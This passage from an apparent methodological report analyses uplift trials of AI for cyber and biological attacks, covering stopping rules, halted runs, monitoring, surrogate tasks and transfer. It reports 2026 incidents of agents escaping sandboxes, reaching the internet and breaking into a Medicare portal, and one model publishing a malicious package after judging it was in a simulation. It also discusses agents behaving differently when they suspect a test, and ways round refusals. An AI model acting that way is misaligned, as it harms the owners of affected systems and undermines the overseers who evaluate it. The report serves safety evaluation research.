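| None | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.005 | 13 | 0.048 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.001 | 15 | About 0.05 |

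An early look will seldom end the trial because there will be few successes. At the trial's true success rates of 15% and 45%, only nine successes are expected with the agent. The trial would have about a 13% chance of crossing the O'Brien–Fleming boundary halfway through, and a smaller chance of crossing the other boundary.

There is also less reason to stop early for success than in medicine. Continuing a drug trial after the drug has proved better denies some patients the better treatment, but nobody in the control arm is harmed by lacking a hacking agent. A strong early result might still help the developer add safeguards sooner, so the independent monitor could share it privately with the developer's safety team and let the trial finish.

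Trials can also stop for futility, when they are unlikely to find an effect even if they continue. Suppose three people in each arm have succeeded by the halfway point. If the agent really raises the success rate from 15% to 45%, the full trial has only about a 21% chance of reaching p < 0.05. A drug company might reasonably stop there and spend the money on another drug.

Stopping an uplift trial early would usually be a mistake, because a finding of no uplift is valuable only if it is precise. With 3 successes out of 20 in each arm, the margin of error for the difference is about 22 percentage points. If the trial continued to 6 out of 40 in each arm, the margin would fall to about 16 points. Neither margin is reassuring, but an AI company could hardly use a result with a 22-point margin to argue that its model is safe.

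A more useful futility check would look at the combined success rate of both arms, which an independent statistician, or even the organisers, can do without learning which arm is ahead. If almost nobody has got past the first stage after a quarter of the runs, the task is too hard to show uplift, and the organisers should redesign it and start again with new participants. Active Site might have noticed the low success rates in DNA assembly this way. But its tasks started at different times over eight weeks, so a low early rate could also have meant that people needed longer.

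The FDA doubts that a full board is practical in a short trial, because enrolment may finish before the members can meet. It suggests planned pauses or an independent monitor instead. Drug researchers often pause before raising the dose. In an uplift trial, the equivalent is to pause before giving the agent more freedom, for example after the first five participants or before opening a connection to a live website. An independent expert and a deputy could monitor a week-long trial. An eight-week laboratory trial could have a small board.

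The FDA also distinguishes harms that a single case can establish from those that require a comparison. For example, the operator can act on a single connection from the range to a real company. But distress or minor accidents at the bench will happen in both arms, so the independent monitor, who can see the figures for each arm, has to judge whether the agent makes them more common.

### How halted runs change the uplift ratio

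In the invented trial, 22 of the 40 people in the agent-assisted arm did not complete the task. Suppose the operators had halted 6 of these 22 runs and none in the control arm. The uplift ratio would then depend on how the organisers count those 6 runs.

| Treatment of the six halted runs | Success with the agent | U | Difference from control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 18 of 40 (45%) | 3.0 | 30 points | 0.007 |
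| Leave them out | 18 of 34 (53%) | 3.5 | 38 points | 0.001 |
| Count them as successes | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4.0 | 45 points | Below 0.001 |

The agent is the same in every row, but if the organisers leave out the halted runs, the result passes the strict 0.005 threshold that it otherwise narrowly misses. People who wanted a dramatic or reassuring finding could choose a row that supports it after seeing the data.

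Medical statisticians call such a halt an intercurrent event, meaning something that happens after people have been assigned to arms and affects either the outcome or how to interpret it. Researchers can handle these events in several ways, depending on the question they want to answer. Active Site listed withdrawal, early departure and breaches of the protocol as intercurrent events. For its main result, it chose the "treatment policy" strategy, which uses each person's outcome regardless of the event. The analysis therefore included the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. The published figures imply that two of them in each arm had grown cells successfully, and the analysis counted those successes.

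This strategy produces the first row of the table when applied to halted runs. It accurately describes what people achieved under the trial's rules, but no safety officer would stop a real attack, so a U of 3.0 may understate the threat.

Leaving the runs out amounts to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the other 34. They might have succeeded more often, if the agents that leave the permitted area are the most capable ones, or less often, if agents leave because they are stuck. Excluding the runs also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, since the remaining 34 people are no longer a random half of the participants.

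Counting halted runs as successes gives an upper limit for the effect of the halts. This is too pessimistic as a main result, but it helps a company decide whether its safeguards can withstand the worst plausible case. If the upper limit is low, the halts don't matter much.

The organisers should preregister the main analysis before the first run. Counting the halted runs as failures seems the best default because it requires no guess, provided the paper also reports the upper limit. A run that reached the goal before the halt should count as a success by any route, as in the dummy-records trial. The plan should cover false alarms separately, since the participant did nothing to cause them. If the operator can't restore such a run, the organisers could offer the participant a fresh attempt on a different copy of the network.

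Analyses of speed need a separate rule for halted runs. Active Site used right-censoring in its analysis of time to success, which treats a person who leaves in week three as someone who might have succeeded later. This works if people leave for reasons unrelated to their progress. It would give misleading results if operators mostly halted agents that had run out of legitimate options, because those agents were less likely to succeed than the rest.

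A better remedy is to continue the halted runs after the session. The organisers can restore the saved copy of the network, close the route the agent tried to use and let the agent carry on without the participant. If it reaches the records in four of the six cases, the success rate would be 55% (22 of 40) and U would be about 3.7. This is an imperfect substitute because the participant is absent, so it should remain a secondary analysis.

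### Monitors who help or know the arm

The expert help in the Los Alamos pilot shows how easily a well-meaning observer can change a result. Live monitoring can do so more subtly, because even a correct safety stop can give the participant information. If the operator says "your agent is attacking the wrong company", the participant learns which machine matters. A neutral message such as "the session has paused" reveals less. Operators should use the same wording in both arms and log anything else they say.

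An operator who watches an agent work knows which arm the participant is in. If operators expect agents to misbehave, they may be quicker to stop an agent than a control participant who does the same thing. Active Site put its two arms in separate rooms, which keeps participants from seeing each other's tools. In an agent trial, though, any observer who entered a room would soon recognise the arm. If each room also had its own safety officer, nobody could separate the effect of the AI from the effect of one officer being stricter than the other.

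The organisers can address the first problem by separating the roles, so that operators never score a run and scorers never learn why it ended. Rotating the observers between the rooms solves the second. After the trial, a reviewer could examine each stop using a log that omits the participant's name, arm and writing style. The reviewer should also see a random sample of runs that nobody stopped, because reviewing only stopped runs can reveal unjustified stops but not missed ones. An agent's commands may still be recognisable by their speed, so the log should leave out the times unless the halting rule depends on them.

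### Pauses, restarts and late notices in 2026

Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, as soon as it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It didn't identify the three incidents until the next day. An uplift trial should also stop on suspicion instead of waiting for proof, since delaying the trial by a day does little harm compared with another break-in.

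Restarting took much longer. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had resumed its external cyber evaluations after pausing them for "several weeks", Reuters reported. Outside testers first had to commit to new practices on isolation, scope and live monitoring. The internal evaluations had stopped only briefly. Some high-risk training environments remained paused pending manual review.

OpenAI also restarted in stages. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It separately paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release. In September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier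 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack the research environments during this pause. The agents escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across boundaries. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred.

That exercise supports the rule that someone must attack a repaired boundary before a trial restarts, because fixing only the original configuration error would have left the other flaws in place. It also shows the value of an outside check. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the vulnerabilities they found in its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

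An eleven-day pause is a serious problem for a trial with people. It would take up about a fifth of an eight-week trial, and participants might forget what they had learned, practise at home or find another job. Organisers should book spare weeks and set a maximum pause, after which they end the trial and analyse the completed runs.

The companies differed most in how quickly they told the people affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. An OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

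| Event | Anthropic's three incidents | OpenAI's Medicare incident |
|---|---|---|
| Access | From April | 19 June |
| Company identified it | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Company contacted the organisations affected | 27 July | 10 September |
| Time from identification to contact | 3 days | At least 29 days |

OpenAI emailed its notice to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

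Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. With very little information, a system's owner can close a hole or save logs that may no longer exist a month later. Waiting has some merit, because a vague warning can alarm people without helping them, but Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and sends regular updates.

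Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, but the organisers of an uplift trial shouldn't wait for a law. They could commit in the protocol to contacting the owner of any affected system within 24 hours of a credible sign of access, including at weekends. The first notice needs only the time, the addresses involved, what the agent appears to have done and the name of somebody who can answer questions. It should omit the trial arm and the results so that sending it doesn't compromise the trial.

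Someone at the affected organisation should confirm that the notice arrived. If nobody replies within a day, the organisers should telephone, and then ask the national cyber security agency to pass the message on. The organisers can collect contact details for every authorised network and supplier before the trial. They should also send the independent monitor a copy of each notice, because they have an interest in deciding that an incident was too small to report.

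## Where surrogate results overstate or understate the real risk

A surrogate task can distort both the success rate of people with AI, which measures how feasible an attack is, and the uplift ratio U, which measures how much the AI contributes. It can overstate one while understating the other.

Suppose the organisers of the invented trial supplied all the materials, and 15% of people succeeded without the agent and 45% with it. A real attacker would first have to obtain the materials. If 40% of novices could do so without the agent and 80% with it, the success rates for the whole attack would be 6% without the agent (0.15 × 0.4) and 36% with it (0.45 × 0.8). The surrogate would have overstated the success rate with the agent, at 45% instead of 36%, but understated U, at 3.0 instead of 6.0.

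| Difference from a real attack | Success rate with AI on the surrogate | U on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers supply materials and equipment | Too high | Too low if the AI would help to obtain them |
| The steps are separate and simpler | Too high | Could be either |
| Failure costs nothing and nobody is hunting the participant | Too high | Could be either |
| The AI refuses less often | Too high | Too high |
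| Participants have less motivation and time | Too low | Could be either |
| Participants use the AI poorly | Too low | Too low |
| Models improve after the trial | Too low | Usually too low |
| The agent recognises a test | Could be either | Could be either |

The sizes of these errors are mostly unknown, because nobody performs the target task.

### Supplied materials and separate steps

Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that they also received 17 ready-made fragments for the DNA task. Few people completed the harder tasks even with this help, which makes the low success rates more convincing. But the trial did not measure how much AI would help people obtain materials and set up a laboratory. An agent that can compare suppliers and fill in orders might be more useful for those steps than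 for the laboratory work.

Separating the steps raises the success rate because errors don't accumulate. It can also hide uplift that builds up along a chain. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4 at each of three steps, the rate for the whole chain would rise by a factor of about 2.7 (1.4³). Active Site's data show no such build-up. The organisers' estimate of U is slightly lower for the whole core sequence than for a single typical task, though both estimates are too uncertain to rule out a build-up. One plausible reason is that the same able people tended to pass several tasks, whichever arm they were in.

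Paper tasks leave out far more. Many people interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* found them highly dubious as stand-ins for real threats, but AI developers still use them because they are quicker and safer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus. The rubric listed 14 elements a plan would need to work. Nobody tried the plans, and the company acknowledges that the trial did not test laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials. Reflection is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

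Active Site's trial also differs from a real attempt because it uses a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. A real pathogen might be easier or harder for a novice to produce. Organisers can ask specialists which is more likely, but they can't test it with novices. A novice working with a real pathogen could also become infected before finishing.

### Attempts that cost nothing

Active Site's participants could try each task as often as they liked. A real attacker who fails may waste scarce material, get hurt or attract attention. The surrogate therefore overstates how many people would eventually succeed.

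A harmless surrogate task may also understate the AI's contribution, because needing fewer attempts matters more when each one risks discovery. If every attempt carries a 10% chance of discovery, someone who needs six attempts has a 53% chance of finishing undiscovered (0.9⁶), while someone who needs three has a 73% chance (0.9³). In the laboratory trial, chatbots did reduce the number of attempts people needed to grow cells, but the success rates did not measure this. However, using an AI company's model can also expose an attacker, since the company may notice the requests and close the account.

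A planning study can estimate the risk that a plot will be discovered. Gupta and colleagues had operational experts judge, for each phase of a plan, how likely security forces were to stop the plot. Their judgments are only opinions about a written plan, but a laboratory trial provides no information about this risk, and a cyber range without defenders provides very little.

### Refusals

Active Site's models ran without safety classifiers, which would probably have reduced the help that a novice with an ordinary subscription could get with a dangerous project. Even with this advantage, the chatbots made no significant difference to the main outcome.

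The problem remains even when the organisers leave the safeguards on, because a harmless task may not trigger them. A model has little reason to refuse a question about growing common laboratory cells. If the same person asked about a dangerous pathogen, the model might refuse, or the person might get the answer by describing the work as harmless. A surrogate task can't show how often each would happen.

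Computer attacks are different in this respect, since breaking into a practice server looks much like breaking into a real one. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals. The figures from Aguirre and colleagues imply that about 16 people, or one in five participants with AI, needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals made participants less efficient but may not have delayed them much. If each follow-up took two minutes, three would take six minutes of an eight-hour session. Refusals probably matter more when they make people give up, and a paid participant with hours left has a reason to ask again.

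Zhang and colleagues report an apparently stronger result from their computer-based biology study. Their abstract says that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information despite safeguards. The detailed results, however, show only that these participants did not indicate any difficulty in what they wrote, so the 89.6% would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it. Participants were also answering test questions, many of them multiple-choice, which are less likely to provoke a refusal than a request for help with an attack. The figure is good evidence that safeguards rarely obstructed participants in this study, but weaker evidence that they would rarely obstruct an attacker.

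Refusals do not always protect the public. An attacker can avoid them by using an open-weight model, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites evidence that a model can give help it would otherwise refuse when it runs inside software that lets it plan and use tools. A trial without safeguards therefore overstates the help an ordinary subscriber can get, but its estimate may be about right for someone who knows how to get around them.

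### Paid volunteers and determined attackers

Attackers may work for months because they believe in a cause. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and forbade them to study the tasks at home. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. Gupta and colleagues tried to narrow the gap in motivation by giving participants an attacker's life story, including how he became radicalised and what he wanted. This can help people plan from the attacker's point of view, but it can't make them as determined as he is.

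Low motivation does not fully explain the failures in the laboratory. Active Site's participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, which suggests considerable persistence. They also lacked some ordinary sources of help. Both arms could read online forums but not post questions, and the organisers blocked email and messaging, whereas an attacker could ask strangers for advice under a pretext.

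More time and determination would raise success rates in both arms, so U could rise or fall. Suppose that after eight weeks 15% of novices succeed without AI and 45% succeed with it, and that after a year the rates are 40% and 60%. U falls from 3.0 to 1.5, even though more novices succeed with AI than before. AI might then mainly save a patient attacker time.

Participants' poor use of the AI is a more direct reason to expect that results understate uplift. In Active Site's chatbot arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, and participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. As the trial went on, people with chatbots lost confidence that the chatbots were helping, while those without chatbots grew more convinced that having one would have helped.

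The images are weaker evidence than they first appear, because participants who uploaded more of them were no more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). Showing people how to use the camera might still have helped, since those who uploaded images may have been the ones having trouble, but the data don't show that it did.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence of untapped capability, since the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. About 83% of the novices tried to check the models' answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the checking may have replaced right answers with wrong ones. Whether deference helps depends on how good the models are. In Active Site's DNA task, where the models often suggested the wrong materials, more deference could have lowered performance.

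An agent should reduce this error because it can take its own photographs and choose its next step. The participant still has to be able to give the agent a sensible goal and notice when it has gone wrong.

### Models that improve after the trial

Active Site's participants received GPT-5 about six weeks into the eight-week trial and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so the result mostly describes models that were already being replaced when the organisers finished collecting data. The organisers advise against treating it as a worst-case estimate, partly because of newer tools built for biology. The organiser who wrote on METR's site adds that outside developers may need months to build software that makes a model more useful, so a trial on the day of release would also miss the improvement.

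The cyber evidence suggests that the error in a surrogate result can become large within months. After RAND's trial ended in January 2026, a coding agent on newer models solved challenges that nearly all the participants had failed.

Improvement can also hide uplift by changing the comparison. Reflection did not compare its model with a search engine. It compared an early version of Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to estimate the additional risk of releasing Beam. Suppose that an existing model multiplies novices' success by 3.0 compared with the internet, and that a new one multiplies it by 3.3. The new model's uplift over the existing one is only 1.1. That figure is relevant to the decision to release the new model, but it would be wrong to conclude that AI hardly helps novices. If each developer compares its model only with the previous one, a series of small increases could add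 up to a large one that no trial reports. (Reflection's study was too small for statistical significance in any case.)

### Agents that recognise a test

A chatbot receives only what the participant types, but an agent explores the range and may find signs that the range is artificial, such as empty mailboxes or a company with no customers. An agent that concludes nobody can get hurt may attack more freely than it would in a real network, in which case the trial will overstate the risk. The trial will understate the risk if the agent refuses or holds back because it suspects that somebody is judging its behaviour.

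The research on whether models can do this is mixed. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" because the strongest study found evidence against it. Two other studies found evidence for it but could not separate real self-knowledge from memorised facts.

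This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and is not a probability. Stricter scoring changes it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues warn that the models they covered are a generation behind the newest ones.

In one of the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package after wrongly deciding that it was in a simulation. This gives more reason for concern because it shows that newer agents can reason about whether they are in a test and act on their conclusion, though it doesn't show how often they recognise a test correctly.

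Organisers can put rough limits on the error by reading the agent's written reasoning. In the invented trial, 18 of the 40 people with an agent succeeded. Suppose that in six of these runs the agent continued only after deciding that the network was a simulation. If it would have refused in a real network, 12 people would have succeeded and U would be 2.0 instead of 3.0. Suppose also that in four failed runs the agent stopped because it thought somebody was testing its honesty. If all four would otherwise have succeeded, the total would be 22 and U would be about 3.7. The organisers could then report a U of 3.0, with a range from 2.0 to 3.7 for this error alone. The true range could be wider, because an agent may recognise a test without writing it down.

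A more realistic range would help only up to a point. None of the 19 studies got the highest rating for how well its findings apply outside the test. Uuk and colleagues think researchers who act responsibly may be unable to achieve that rating for the most dangerous properties.

### Two surrogates for the same worry

Two studies tested whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without them, while Active Site estimates that chatbots made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. The obvious explanation is that AI helps people with the thinking but not with the manual work.

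Part of the gap arises because 4.16 is an odds ratio, while the reported accuracies give a U of about 3.4. At a control accuracy of 5%, the odds ratio's 95% confidence interval converts to a U of about 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps Active Site's interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The computer-based result also looks larger because accuracy started low, rising by about 12 percentage points from a base of roughly 5%. In the laboratory, the share of people who grew cells successfully rose by more than 13 points, but from a much higher base, so U was only 1.25. The individual tasks differ even more.

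| Task | Without AI | With AI | U | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer: virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +23 points |
| Computer: designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61 points |
| Computer: long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −5 points |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | +14 points |
| Laboratory: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | −3 points |

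The computer rows give average scores, and the laboratory rows give the share of people who succeeded. An average score of 50% could mean that everyone got half the answers right, but a 50% success rate means that half the people completed the task.

The long virology problem is one of two tasks that fit badly with the idea that AI helps at the computer but not at the bench. It was done entirely on a computer and showed no uplift. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. If their explanation is right, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from help with finding information, and it would shrink for an attacker who already had the right document.

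Assembling DNA is the other awkward case. Part of that task was choosing the right fragments and reagents, which people do at a screen, yet the chatbot arm showed no gain. On the computer-based task of designing fragments, the gain was 61 points, though this estimate is imprecise because only 47 people were spread over all the coding problems and both groups. The task was also different, and the people doing it had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, which may have helped them get more out of the models.

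Both studies used similar models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models don't explain the gap. The comparison shows that a result on a computer-based surrogate can't stand in for a laboratory result. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from manual work, because the participants, tasks and measures also differed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift mainly affects digital tasks, but its warning against comparing such estimates directly is easier to defend. A better comparison would have the same people plan a procedure at a computer and then carry it out, with the organisers scoring both parts.

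### The dispute over the laboratory result

Many people read Active Site's result as reassuring. The organiser who wrote on METR's site says the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters, and that several of them lowered their risk estimates somewhat. He also values it as a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

The result is more reassuring in absolute terms than its wide uncertainty suggests. For completing the core sequence, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the arms runs from about 10 percentage points worse with chatbots to 7 points better, which would exclude a gain of 10 points. The interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, but the success rate is low, so even a large relative increase would be a small absolute one.

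Whether 7 points would be acceptable depends on their consequences. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert estimates to convert a gain in capability into a risk. In its main scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

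GovAI's estimate is speculative, but it illustrates why a U of 1.4 on a surrogate doesn't mean 1.4 times the risk. The risk also depends on how many people would try and what they could do with the product. Even a few percentage points could matter if the consequences are this severe. The laboratory trial makes the 10-point gain unlikely for mid-2025 chatbots if its tasks resemble the real work. However, most of its participants were undergraduates, and it did not test attack planning.

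Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with partial training may need help with only one or two steps, so a model could make that person dangerous long before it could guide a beginner through the whole process. A trial of novices would then reveal the danger too late. The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, lends some support to this view because the cult had members with scientific degrees.

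The reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. If one person in 10 million would attempt such an attack, a country with 250 million untrained adults and 500,000 trained biologists would have an expected 25 attackers among the untrained and 0.05 among the biologists. Novices would then account for five times as much of the risk as biologists if a biologist were 100 times as likely to succeed, but only half as much if a biologist were 1,000 times as likely. So the argument depends on how much more likely biologists are to succeed, which nobody knows for the target task, and on the assumption that both groups are equally likely to want to attack.

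The existing trials don't settle who gains most from AI help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, but the difference was not statistically reliable. In Active Site's trial, previous biology experience made no significant difference to how much chatbots helped people grow cells (p = 0.27), but no participant had much laboratory experience, so the comparison covers only a narrow range. The organiser on METR's site points out that experts would be harder to study, because they are difficult to recruit and their research needs stricter oversight.

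A different criticism is that people overestimate the importance of tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a later analysis that argues this and reports that newer models can give accurate guidance on producing a real pathogenic virus. Accurate guidance would remove one cause of the failures in 2025, when models often gave wrong advice. But until novices try to follow such guidance on a harmless equivalent, the finding is evidence only about the quality of the instructions.

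The trial organisers' post on METR's site says that trials like this one may overestimate or underestimate the real effect of AI. It describes underestimation as an important possibility for safety testing, because participants may be slow to learn how to use the models.

The low success rates probably overestimate what similar people could have done in a real attack with the same models and the same amount of time. Active Site supplied the materials, allowed unlimited attempts and removed the safety classifiers, all of which should have made success easier than in a real attack. There is weaker evidence that better use of the chatbots would have changed the outcome. Whether the trial overestimates or underestimates U is much less certain, because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody has measured how much AI helps with those steps.

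## Testing whether surrogate results carry over to the target task

Transfer is the extent to which a result on the surrogate task holds for the target task. Researchers can't test it directly, by running the same trial with each task and seeing whether the first result predicts the second, because they are not allowed to run the trial with the target task. If they were, they wouldn't need the surrogate. Every other method relies on an assumption in place of the missing trial, and the methods differ mainly in how much of that assumption researchers can check.

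### A score for how similar two tasks are

Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing every task by 18 features, each with a value between 0 and 1 in their example. Four features describe the thinking involved, such as complexity, and six describe fields of knowledge, such as biology and programming. Another four describe resources, such as tools and materials, and the last four describe risk, such as how easily others could detect the activity. A formula combines the features into a similarity score:

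S = Σwᵢpᵢtᵢ / (Σwᵢpᵢ × Σwᵢtᵢ)

Here pᵢ and tᵢ are the values of feature i for the surrogate (the proxy) and the target, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. (This S is unrelated to the synergy ratio, for which Vaccaro and colleagues use the same letter.) A second formula turns S into the probability that the surrogate is valid, meaning that uplift on it correlates well enough with uplift on the target:

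P(valid) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁S)]

In their worked example, the surrogate task is designing a protocol for making a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target task is planning how to acquire biological materials that have both legitimate and harmful uses. They give S = 0.78 and assume, for illustration, that β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, so the exponent is −0.75 − 1.59 × 0.78 ≈ −1.99 and P(valid) ≈ 0.88.

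Readers can't reproduce the 0.78, because the paper lists the features but not the weights. Different weights can give very different values for the same two tasks.

| Weights | S | P(valid) |
|---|---|---|
| Published example, weights not listed | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Equal for all 18 features, adding up to 1 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Equal for the four risk features only, adding up to 1 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Set to 1 for every feature | 0.06 | 0.70 |

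With equal weights adding up to 1, the surrogate scores 1.22 against itself, whereas an ordinary similarity measure gives any task a score of 1 against itself and never goes higher. Cosine similarity, the usual choice, gives 0.90 for the two tasks in the example. It would be an improvement, but it doesn't account for the overall size of the values. A trivial task rated 0.1 on every feature and an extremely demanding one rated 0.9 on every feature would get a perfect score. A measure based on the distance between the values would avoid this.

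The assumed coefficients are also generous, since they give a P(valid) of 0.68 even when S is 0 and the two tasks share no features. Researchers are supposed to estimate the coefficients from data, so the 0.88 illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence about the protein task.

The paper also gives two different standards for validity. The main text sets the threshold at an R² above 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. The appendix sets it at a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of only about 0.06. A surrogate that just meets the appendix's standard would reduce the typical error in predicting uplift on the target by about 3%, compared with always guessing the average. A surrogate with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it by 13%.

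Even if surrogate and target results correlate perfectly, researchers also need to know how large an effect on the target corresponds to a given effect on the surrogate. If three agents had uplift ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on the surrogate and 3, 6 and 9 on the target, the correlation would be 1, but anyone who took the surrogate's figures literally would badly underestimate the danger.

To estimate the coefficients, Vaccaro and colleagues would measure uplift on both tasks in many surrogate-target pairs. For the most dangerous targets, this would require running the forbidden trial. Researchers could instead use pairs of harmless tasks and treat one task in each pair as the target, but they would then have to assume that the relation extends to dangerous tasks. The measurements would also take a lot of work, because distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from zero with 80% probability requires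 about 123 pairs, or 246 measurements of uplift.

The procedure has two further gaps. It calculates one correlation across all the pairs, but the second formula depends on whether each pair is valid, so researchers would have to test every pair with several AI systems. The appendix also suggests learning the best weights by maximising the number of pairs that reach the required correlation. Changing the weights cannot change that number, because they affect only S and not the measured uplift.

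Vaccaro and colleagues present this as an example implementation that still needs empirical validation, and they expect experts to revise the features. The list of features is already more useful than the score because it shows where the surrogate differs from the target. In their example, the two tasks differ by at most 0.2 on the first 14 features but by 0.4 to 0.6 on all four risk features. Both tasks are written plans, and the list has no separate feature for manual skill or for whether people carry out the steps or only describe them. An executed-action trial would need these features, because its results may depend on them more than on the field of knowledge.

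### Harmless tasks arranged as a ladder

Researchers can also order several harmless tasks by how closely they resemble the target, and test whether the result on each one predicts the result on the next. For an attack on a company, the tasks might run from written questions to single hacking puzzles, a cyber range without defenders, a range with defenders, and finally a real company's network, with the owner's permission. This table gives invented uplift ratios for three agents on the first four tasks.

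| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Single puzzles | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Range without defenders | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Range with defenders | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The first three tasks all rank the agents in the same order, with agent C as the most dangerous. But if defenders easily notice agent C, its advantage almost disappears on the defended range. The organisers discover this only because they can test the agents on this fourth rung. Otherwise, they might expect agent C to be the most dangerous there as well.

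Nobody can test the step from the highest harmless rung to the target. A prediction for that step assumes that the real attack contains no new obstacle that affects the two arms differently, and that people and agents behave the same way when the harm is real. Good predictions on lower rungs make these assumptions more plausible, especially if each rung added a new kind of difficulty, but they can't confirm them.

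Errors can grow along the ladder. If each step can change U by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, four steps in the same direction can change it by a factor of about 5. A U of 3.0 on the lowest rung could then mean anything from 0.6 to 15 on the target. The highest rung is only one step from the target, so the same U there could mean 2.0 to 4.5. The organisers should therefore base their conclusion on the highest rung they can reach and use the lower ones to estimate the usual error per step.

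A useful series of tasks needs the same agents, the same kind of participants and comparable scoring throughout. Each participant should attempt only one task, chosen at random, because practice on the puzzles would help on the range. The organisers should also write down their prediction for the next task, with an interval, before they test it. They will need more than a few agents, because three agents would rank in the same order on two tasks by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five agents. Running the agents without participants would make it easier to test many of them, but would show only whether the agents' own success carries over.

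The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues and Active Site's laboratory trial look like two rungs of such a ladder. If they were, the computer-based results would have predicted the laboratory results badly. But the trials' participants and tasks differed too much for this to be more than a warning that surrogate results may not carry over.

Vaccaro and colleagues' review of earlier studies includes a smaller comparison. Anthropic measured uplift from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on planning to acquire a biological weapon and on reconstructing a virus. Opus 4 had uplift ratios of 2.5 on the first task and 1.82 on the second, while Sonnet 3.7 had 1.5 and 1.32. The models ranked in the same order both times, but with two models this would happen half the time by chance. Sonnet 3.7 apparently also had an uplift ratio of 2.1 in an earlier test of acquisition planning, so its results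 differed more between two tests of similar tasks than between the two different tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want to predict uplift from benchmarks, the standard tests run on models without human participants. Researchers would fit a regression to past trials, estimate U for each new model from its benchmark scores, and repeat the human trial only for spot checks or when the estimate passed a threshold. This would help because models change faster than anyone can run trials. But the paper's review contains only nine values of U, from five studies with different tasks. A regression on eight benchmarks could fit all nine values exactly and still fail to predict U for new models.

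### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

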